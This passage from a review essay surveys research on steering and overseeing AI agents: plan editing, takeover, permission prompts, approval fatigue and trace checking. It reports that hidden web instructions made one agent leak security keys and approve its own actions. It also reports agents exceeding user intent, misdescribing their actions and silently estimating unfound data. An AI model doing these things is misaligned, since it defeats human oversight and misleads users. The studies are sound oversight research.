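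**Direct editing.** Shneiderman's direct manipulation also works on generated text. In *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023), which was built on the model behind ChatGPT at the time, a user selects a word, types "synonym" and gets a replacement. The model receives the whole passage as context but rewrites only the selection, and the software puts the new text in place. The rest can't change, whatever the model does, which is a stronger guarantee than prompting the model not to change anything else.

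Twelve people used this system and a copy of ChatGPT to edit stories, code and simple drawings. With direct editing, tasks took an average of 56 seconds and 1.9 prompts, compared with 117 seconds and 3.7 prompts with the copy of ChatGPT. Participants also rated their results as closer to the target, except for code, with scores of 4.8 out of 5 compared with 3.9. The tasks favoured direct editing, since three of the four kinds involved specific parts of the work. For the fourth kind, such as putting a whole story into the future tense, participants went back to ordinary prompts.

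**Branching.** In a chat, a user who dislikes a change can ask the model to reverse it, but the mistake and the request both stay in the conversation and can affect later replies. A branching interface lets the user return to an earlier version and continue from there. Masson and colleagues cite several such designs but chose a simple undo button for their own system. The picture-choosing experiment comes closest to measuring the effect of branching. Each choice opened a new branch, but participants could not go back to branches they had passed over. *PolyGandr* (2026) extends the idea with a map of many sampled outputs. The user picks a starting point, two contrasting examples that define a direction, and how far to move.

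### Copyright as a test of authorship

A January 2025 US Copyright Office report on works made with AI helps show which of these controls make someone an author under American law. According to the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can protect AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". The Office concluded that, with generally available technology, prompts alone "do not provide sufficient human control" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025).

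The Office illustrated this with an AI picture of a cat. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains that the prompt did not specify the cat's breed, coloring, size, pose or expression, or the clothes under its robe. It also did not request the human hand that appeared in the picture. The Office rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes a difference. The steerability experiments lend the Office's position some support, since five rounds of prompting brought people only slightly closer to matching a picture they could see.

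Other ways of working can qualify. LexBlog lists three that the report discusses: using AI as an assisting tool, putting human-made elements into the output, and creatively arranging or modifying what the AI generates. The biologist's contribution could therefore count if her own drawing is still recognisable in the finished picture, or if she makes substantial changes by hand. A vividness slider probably would not be enough, because it leaves most of the picture to the model.

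The legal test resembles the idea that authorship means deciding a work's content and form, but it is narrower because copyright protects expression, not ideas. If the biologist worked out her whole argument and had a model write it up, she would have decided most of what matters in a proposal but might have no claim to the wording. The conclusion about prompts also depends on current technology. If a model reliably produced every detail that a long prompt specified, the Office's reason for excluding prompts would be much weaker.

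### Where steering fails

Many people find out what they want only by looking at results. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) describe a system they designed for such people, which asks questions and offers pictures as answers. When someone wants an app icon for a hiking club, it might show mountains, boots, backpacks and trails and ask which should be the main element. It chooses the questions that should most reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants, and adds each answer to a list of requirements that the user can edit.

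In a study with 128 people, those who used this system rated the match between the picture and their intentions 19.8% higher than those who wrote prompts. Wen and colleagues think the questions helped people form their intentions as well as express them. That makes the ratings hard to interpret, because someone who picks mountains because the system suggested them may still be very satisfied with the match. The steerability gap has the same limitation, because it is defined as if each picture's value to the user stays the same while she works.

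Adding more controls may not solve the problem, because each one takes effort to understand. Wen and colleagues note that tools for sketching or for inspecting a model's attention can require skills that novices lack, and that comparing many candidates can overwhelm people. Controls can also interfere with one another. Four sliders form six pairs that might interact, and ten form 45. Mallavarapu and Gu limited their tool to three automatic sliders per text and removed near-duplicates. None of these experiments varied the number of controls, so they don't show how many are too many.

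Long tasks are even harder to steer, because they often have no single output to adjust. If the biologist shortens her project from three years to two, the aims, staffing and budget all have to change, and no slider or selected passage covers all of them. She could request each change separately, but errors might build up as they did over eight picture edits. If an agent has spent an hour searching papers and choosing methods before she sees a draft, the decisions she would most want to change may not be visible in the text. To change them, she would need to steer the agent while it works, for example by editing its plan.

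## Planning with an agent and taking over mid-task

The biologist can steer a long-running agent by changing its plan before it starts or by taking over some of the work while it runs. Several recent systems offer both, but they differ in how easily a person can revise the plan after seeing the first results.

### Sharing a research plan

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe a document editor in which a researcher and an agent work from the same plan. Before building it, they interviewed nine doctoral students about how they plan projects. The students wanted help finding literature but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said they got ideas by tinkering with what they read.

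The paper's running example is a fictional researcher, Nora, who wants to find new ways for AI agents to get feedback from people. She highlights this question in her project notes, and the agent offers several plans. The plan she picks appears in the document as a list of steps, such as brainstorming topics, searching for papers and making connections between them. A switch beside each step assigns it to her or the agent. She leaves the searching to the agent and keeps the jobs of choosing a few papers to start from and working out how the papers relate.

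She then rewrites one step to look for prominent authors. The later steps no longer make sense, so the system replaces them. She can run the whole plan or go one step at a time, and the results of each step open in a side panel. She removes some older papers from a less relevant venue there, and can also add papers the agent missed. When the agent reaches a step assigned to her, it stops and waits. Later, she is unsatisfied with the agent's account of the papers' common themes, so she takes over that step and reads the papers herself. If she changes a step that has already run, she can rerun it, and the agent redoes the rest of the plan with the new results.

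Nora decides how much of each step to automate, so Cocoa's designers didn't have to decide that in advance. To test this approach, Feng and colleagues asked 16 researchers, all in or near computer science, to each work on two open questions from their own projects. They used Cocoa for one question and a chat assistant for the other. Both systems had the same underlying agent and literature search tools.

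Participants rated how easily they could steer each system on a five-point scale. The median was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than chat. Ratings for ease of use and for the usefulness of the results didn't differ significantly. Participants spent 54% of the session reading output with chat but only 34% with Cocoa. With Cocoa, they spent 15% of the session correcting the agent's results or doing steps themselves, compared with 3% for the nearest equivalent in chat. Even so, they edited only 28 of the 86 steps they ran. The study shows that people felt more able to steer with Cocoa, but no outside judge rated the work, so it doesn't show whether they did better research. Cocoa also differed from the chat assistant in several ways, so it is unclear which feature helped.

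Most participants in the lab gave every step to the agent. Some were curious about what it could do, and one said there wasn't enough time to do the steps themselves. Seven participants then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, including close reading, developing arguments and working out what was new about an idea. One often kept the final step because it concerned the project's main innovation, and did not trust the agent with something nobody had done before. Short experiments may therefore underestimate how much authorship people want to keep, although these seven had volunteered to continue and may have liked the tool more than the others.

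### Taking over the browser

Nora can correct a list of papers at any time, but an agent that acts on websites can spend money or send a form, so its user needs a way to stop it before it does. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system from Microsoft Research for this kind of work. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes a plan and assigns its steps to other agents that browse the web, write code or handle files. The Orchestrator can also assign a step to the user, but it is instructed to do so only for clarification or after the other agents have failed.

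Suppose an employee wants a seat on tomorrow's shuttle to work. The Orchestrator drafts a plan, and the employee corrects the booking link, specifies the pick-up spot and presses a button to accept. The Orchestrator then keeps checking whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. If the plan no longer makes sense, the Orchestrator writes a new one and asks the employee to approve it. The employee can watch the browser live. When the agent picks a seat, the employee pauses it, clicks a different seat in the same window and hands back control. The agent stops again so the employee can enter payment details and approve the booking.

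Meanwhile, a second session is summarising new research papers for the same employee, and a marker shows when either session needs attention. Afterwards, the employee can check the booking against the trace, which records the agent's plans, actions and screenshots, and can save the plan for the next trip.

Developers decide in advance which kinds of action need approval. Uploading a file always does and scrolling never does. Only some button clicks can be undone, so a language model judges whether each click needs approval. These decisions depend on how hard an action is to undo, whereas LookOut's thresholds also depended on how likely the user was to want the action.

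Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on the system, such as fake update notices and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None worked with the default protections. With the protections off, hidden instructions could make the agent leak private security keys, and even log in to its own interface and approve its own actions, bypassing the safeguard of human approval.

The researchers measured the value of human help on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that can require browsing, coding and reading files. A language model simulated the user.

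| Who helped | Questions answered correctly | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | – |
| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user with a human-written plan for each question | 51.9% | 10% |

The agent rarely asked for help, but it also got help in other ways. The simulated user commented on its plans and supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to give one. In the version with human-written plans, the simulated user supplied the answer in 18% of tasks, so some of the large gain may come from a second model answering the question.

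The study with real people had no comparison group. Twelve people who already knew other agents ran three tasks at once. The tasks were ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Participants gave the system a respectable usability score of 75 out of 100, but only five said they would like to use it often. Many edited the plan before it started, usually to add a preference. Changes during the run were less reliable, and one participant complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four wanted to go back to a finished step, change it and continue from there, which Cocoa lets people do.

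### Teams and agents working alone

In *CowPilot*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to compare people working with an agent to an agent working alone, which neither of the two user studies above did. The extension highlights the agent's next action and carries it out after five seconds unless the user objects. The user can pause the agent, do part of the task and let it resume. The extension records what the user did so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

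The researchers tested it on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of common kinds of website.

| Who did the task | Success | Agent's steps | Person's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | – |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | – |
| Person with Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | – | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, the person took only 15% of the steps, and the pair succeeded about twice as often as the agent alone. The pair's six-point advantage over the person alone is much less certain, because it amounts to fewer than two of the 27 tasks. Three of the paper's authors acted as the users, and they presumably knew what the agent tended to get wrong. With the much weaker Llama model, the person did almost half the work, and the pair succeeded less often than the person alone.

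People usually stepped in when the agent was stuck or had done something obviously wrong, such as opening a list of customers when it needed a list of orders. Mistakes like these are easy to see in five seconds, but a less obvious one would go ahead by default, as would any action while the user was looking away.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) used tasks that leave more room for personal preference and expertise. The person and the agent share a workspace where either can edit or send a message at any time. In the main study, 99 people took part in 150 sessions, 50 for each task. They compared the results with what an autonomous agent had produced from the initial request.

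| Task | Preferred the team's result | Satisfaction with the collaboration (1–5) | Share of the person's actions that changed or used the workspace directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 86% | 3.78 | 24% |
| Analysing a table of data | 74% | 4.06 | 21% |
| Writing a related-work section | 66% | 3.06 | 32% |

The autonomous agent was at a disadvantage because it didn't receive the information people gave their own agent as they worked. Being able to give that information is a real benefit of working together, but it means the comparison largely measures how well the result suited one particular user. The people who wrote about related research were most like the biologist. They often had firm views on how to organise the papers and had to give step-by-step instructions. They worked directly in the document more than the other groups and were the least satisfied.

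The researchers found communication failures in 65% of the sessions. Agents worked without telling people what they were doing, didn't report that they had finished, or described their actions wrongly. In 40% of sessions the agent lost track of the situation, for example by asking about something the user had already explained. These failures matter for control because a person who doesn't know what the agent has done can't tell whether to step in. Real users still always got a finished result, which Shao and colleagues attribute to people's determination to complete the task.

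Simulated users were less successful at this. In trip planning with GPT-4o, the autonomous agent finished within the 30-step limit 87% of the time, compared with 74% for the best collaborative version, although the collaborative version's finished plans scored higher (0.67 compared with 0.59 out of 1). In data analysis, just allowing the agent to send messages lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.41 to 0.31. The score rose to 0.43 when the agent first had to decide whether to act, send a message or wait, much the same choice that Horvitz gave LookOut.

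Letting both the person and the agent act at any time also seems to help. Professional travel planners and data analysts tried the system as designed and in a version that made person and agent take turns. In each task, 70% preferred the system as designed. One participant said the agent had started working like a real teammate, without waiting for every instruction.

Newer models now outperform all the models used in these studies. Cocoa appeared in 2026, but its lab study used GPT-4o in late 2024. GPT-4o also powered the agents in Collaborative Gym's study with real users and gave CowPilot its best results. Magentic-UI used GPT-4o and o4-mini. An agent that fails at half of its web tasks leaves a person plenty to fix, so CowPilot's advantage over the agent alone would probably be much smaller today. The advantage in trip planning may last longer, because someone still has to tell even a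 much stronger model that a traveller hates early flights.

### When the agent calls on the person

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual arrangement by having the agent run the whole task and call on the person much as it would call on a search engine. Beforehand, the person fills in a questionnaire about their abilities, their knowledge and the decisions they want to authorise. The agent then divides the task into parts and consults the person when a part needs their judgement, private information or permission.

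Thirty-two people tried this, half of them planning trips and half outlining stories. Each also did a similar task with an ordinary chat assistant, also based on GPT-4o, that they had to direct themselves. Trip plans scored 87% for accuracy when the agent led and 73% when the person did. Independent raters preferred the agent-led story outlines, with an average win rate of 61% to 37%. Story writers reported about a fifth less mental effort when the agent led, but the reduction for trip planners was not statistically significant.

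These results suggest that people can do better when someone else manages the work. They don't show that the agent needed the people, because Tang and colleagues didn't test the agent alone.

The arrangement resembles the question groups in Maier and colleagues' experiments, where people also supplied content by answering a model's questions, but here the agent also decides which parts of the task to ask about. It might ask the biologist ten sensible questions about her budget and preferred methods without asking whether she is testing the right hypothesis. Some participants said they felt "carried along", and Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints to make the person's control and authorship more explicit.

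### What a plan leaves undecided

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether reviewing a plan also helps people judge if an agent deserves their trust. The study involved 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an even older model. The agent carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, three with a correct initial plan and three with a flawed one. One group could edit the plans, another could correct each action, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither.

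The researchers counted trust as well placed if someone trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was well placed about half the time in all four groups, so editing plans made no difference. People mostly trusted whatever plan they saw. When the task was to book a television repair, their trust was well placed at most 10% of the time in any group. The researchers suspect that the plans' clear, logical layout made them convincing even when they were wrong.

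User involvement also had mixed effects on the results. The table shows how often the agent completed three of the tasks correctly and the average for all six.

| Task | No involvement | Edit plan | Correct actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Change alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
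| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so the second transaction was lost unless someone noticed and split the step. The alarm plan was already right, and people's edits made it worse. The trip to Japan shows the limits of planning most clearly, because the plan was correct but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only people who could correct the agent's actions had a chance to fix this, and most of them missed the error. Nobody could revise the plan once the agent had started.

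These participants were running errands for someone else, with all the requirements written down, so they had no preferences or private knowledge to add, which may be why editing helped them so little. In contrast, the employee booking a shuttle knew the right pick-up spot, and Nora knew of papers that a colleague had recommended. Editing a plan is probably more useful for telling the agent things like these than for catching its mistakes.

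Better models will make fewer mistakes in carrying out a plan, but a plan will still leave some choices open. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that one participant did not live in Washington State, which affected the ticket prices. A plan that said "find the ticket prices" would not have revealed this assumption, and the agent would not have needed approval to look up a price, because that action is not irreversible. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which used Magentic-UI to study how people find errors, also describes decisions that affect the result but don't seem important enough to interrupt the user.

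The biologist could run into the same problem. She might approve the step "choose a method for measuring heat damage", and the agent might then choose one that needs a microscope her laboratory doesn't have. If she ran the plan one step at a time, as in Cocoa, and checked each result, she could catch this before the agent built a budget around it. She could also ask for a more detailed plan, but it would take longer to review and still couldn't include choices that depend on what the agent finds along the way.

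## Approving an agent's actions one by one

Many agents don't offer a plan to edit. They choose every step themselves and ask the person for permission before some of them. A permission prompt is the most limited form of shared initiative, because the person can only veto what the agent has chosen. Suppose the biologist's agent asks to run a program called build_budget.py. She can allow it or refuse, but the request doesn't show what the program will put in the budget, and refusing gives the agent no information about what she would have preferred.

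Prompts that ask the user to approve each action are a standard safeguard. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of the 15 systems it surveys ask for approval of single commands or calls to other software. People often can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

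### Commands and plans in Claude Code

The most extensive usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its paid individual and team plans would start in auto mode, in which an AI classifier, rather than the user, checks risky actions. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

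Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people click without reading, but careful readers would also approve nearly all the prompts if nearly all the commands were harmless. The comparison with plans is imperfect too, because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants. Still, it suggests that people are willing to say no when asked about the content of their work.

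Many users had also reduced how often the agent asked for approval. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (text instructions to the computer), and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### One dangerous command per person

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about the prompts.

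Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that stopped a command whenever either the tester or the classifier objected would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding the tester to the classifier would therefore have stopped 6 more commands, a gain of just over half a percentage point.

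The testers did even worse on the commands the classifier missed. They refused about 5% of those, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. If the testers and the classifier had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses. Some of the missed commands probably looked harmless to anyone who saw only the text. A second checker is most useful when it knows something the first one doesn't, and a tester new to a project knows very little about it.

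Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline comes from comparing people who saw it at different points. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose those points at random, so people who answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through prompts faster from the start.

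The experiment also includes no count of false alarms. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly fills this gap. On 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user intended. This is higher than the experiment's 11% miss rate, but the sample is very small.

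The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to ordinary approval prompts. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The classifier is therefore weakest at judging what the user meant, which the user knows better than it does. For example, a user who says "clean up" a set of proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

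### Harm in real use

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Harm rated at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a company's working database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

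This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. People may prefer manual approval for work in which mistakes do the most damage. The percentages also exclude sessions that the safety system didn't flag. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones (invented rates, since Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones), serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones, and manual approval would look slightly safer. The real rates could just as easily make the gap wider than the reported percentages suggest.

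Both comparisons come from Anthropic, which sells the product and has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more sets of code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But Willison points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

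For the question of authorship, the choice of baseline matters most. The experiment shows that a classifier is better than a person at judging isolated commands in someone else's project, but it doesn't compare the classifier with a person who has shaped the plan, taken some of the steps and knows what the files are for. Such a person might notice much more. But in the one close test so far, He and colleagues' experiment with simulated errands, people who could edit an agent's plan were no better at judging whether to trust it than people who couldn't.

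### Prompts that show more

The prompt in such experiments can also be poor. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but the agent filled the file with raw invoice data a few steps earlier, and no one could tell that from the request alone.

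Eighty volunteers each received one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke a rule the user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
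| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from pulling the facts together in one statement could be due to chance, but people decided somewhat faster with the statement than with the log.

Even with the short description, people refused 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that half of all the requests were unsafe, so anyone paying attention soon learned to expect them. Unsafe requests are rare in everyday use, so a better prompt would probably help less there than it did here.

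In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested plain-language prompts on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

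In a second group, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9%, so fewer prompts didn't lead people to refuse more. This casts doubt on the hope that people would read prompts closely if a classifier handled the routine ones first, although both ten and 18 prompts are far fewer than a programmer may see in a day.

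A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. People in all three groups felt highly in control, so this feeling did not indicate how well they were protected.

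Not every approval in this experiment was a mistake. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have wanted, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. An approval prompt can work reasonably well when the person understands how it describes the action and cares about what the action affects.

### Approval fatigue

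Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. Surveys suggest that developers know it affects them. Of the 107 practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Attention does vary with apparent risk, since 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

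Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests they did get. Even among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't.

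Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to carelessly approve sensitive actions, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. This fits the results with better prompts, because these developers had something concrete to look at, but they may also be more careful people.

Some of this inattention is reasonable. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. People in Hossain and colleagues' study spent 16 seconds on each of the shortest prompts. At that rate, a programmer would read for about four and a half hours before meeting a dangerous one. With the fullest prompts, it would take more than nine hours. Each request therefore leaves less attention for the next, which the designer of a single prompt can easily overlook.

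Fatigue also makes approvals unreliable evidence of what a person wants. If the biologist approves 200 requests to edit her files, a system might infer that she is happy with the edits, when she has only stopped reading the requests. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. They also suggest letting people show whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach, which would give them slightly more say in the direction of the work than a simple veto does.

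In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame the design of oversight rather than the people doing it. A user has to do their own task while judging the safety of each step, remembering the agent's plan and foreseeing what might go wrong. The information they need arrives quickly and in pieces, at moments the agent chooses. On this view, the 13.6% results from designers giving people an almost impossible job, and replacing those people with a classifier is only one possible remedy.

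### From approving to watching

Experienced users have already moved towards a different kind of oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, analysed millions of interactions, at a time when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is stopped.)

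Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they oversee the agent. Those who approve each step have little reason to interrupt the agent because they can stop it by refusing, while those who let it run have to watch and step in.

The figures fit this account but don't establish it. More than nine in ten turns passed without an interruption, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often. People who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who give up after ten, and they may take on harder tasks. The study also doesn't show how many harmful actions anyone stopped.

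When people interrupt an agent, they mostly do so to redirect its work. The most common reason for interrupting Claude Code, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Their main reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% said they had stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. As with plans and prompts, people focus more on what the agent is making than on whether each command is safe.

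The agent can also stop on its own and let the user decide how to proceed. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it offered the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time and requested approval or confirmation 11% of the time. A choice between approaches gives the user more say in the result than a permission prompt does, because the answer changes what gets made. However, the agent still decides when to ask and which options to offer, and Anthropic cautions that it may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong points.

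From these results, Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, and that what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Its own evidence on prompts supports the case against requiring approval for every action, but effective monitoring is harder to achieve. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone monitoring an agent has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens, then immediately understand a complicated situation, and that long use of automation erodes the skills this takes. They propose deliberate pauses at important points and displays that help people catch up with what the agent has done. They base this on earlier research into automation and haven't tested an agent built this way.

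Watching an agent is also more effective in programming than in many other fields, because a developer can run the code to see whether it works. The biologist has no such test for her proposal, so she has to recognise a weak argument as she watches the agent write it.

Designers could keep permission prompts only for actions that can't be undone. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a person would see about eight prompts for every thousand actions and might have the patience to read them. The biologist's agent could then choose the methods, write the aims and fill in the budget without stopping, and ask her only before it submitted the form, but she would then have to check the whole proposal at once.

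## Checking finished work and keeping the skill to check it

If the biologist's agent stops only before it submits the form, she has a finished proposal to check. She can read the proposal or the agent's trace of what it did. Either way, she has to know enough about the work to recognise a mistake, and after a year of leaving proposals to an agent she may know less than she used to.

### Reading the trace

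Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people checking the web agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first used the pizza, tuna-recipe and aquarium tasks from Mozannar and colleagues' user study, and participants could step in whenever they liked. The aquarium task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none arrived at the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and remarked that this defeated the point, but trusted it anyway. Even the easiest task, ordering a pizza, went wrong in one of nine attempts. The trace listed three items in the cart and the participant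 believed it, but the cart held only two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter versions. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A cited summary explained the answer in a few sentences linked to screenshots. The third design listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. In the second study, people used these designs to judge answers the agent had already produced.

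| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The list did best, but the sample was small. People caught 15 of 23 wrong answers with the list and 9 of 23 with the flowchart. Each design also had its own set of tasks, so the list's errors may have been easier to catch.

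The third study was better controlled. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with a design that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant steps in the trace. Half the answers were wrong. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which show the effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New design | Effect size (*g*) |
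|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either design, and that the small gain in accuracy came from rejecting two fewer right answers with the new one. When people missed an error, they felt surer of themselves with the new design than with the old one.

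An experiment in which 12 people each try two designs can reliably detect only effect sizes of roughly 0.9 or more, so these studies can't establish which design is best. They are more useful for discovering how people fail. Three of the six people whose agent estimated a price overlooked the estimate. The true share could be from about 12% to 88%, but even 12% would matter to someone relying on the answer.

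Conditions in the third study also favoured catching errors. Participants knew that some answers might be wrong, and many used the browser to redo the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life, so people probably catch fewer errors in ordinary use.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and one thought they could have followed a similar process. That is a fair way to judge a plan, but many of the mistakes happened while the agent was carrying its plan out. For example, a box labelled "find the child's ticket price" looks the same whether the agent read the price or guessed it.

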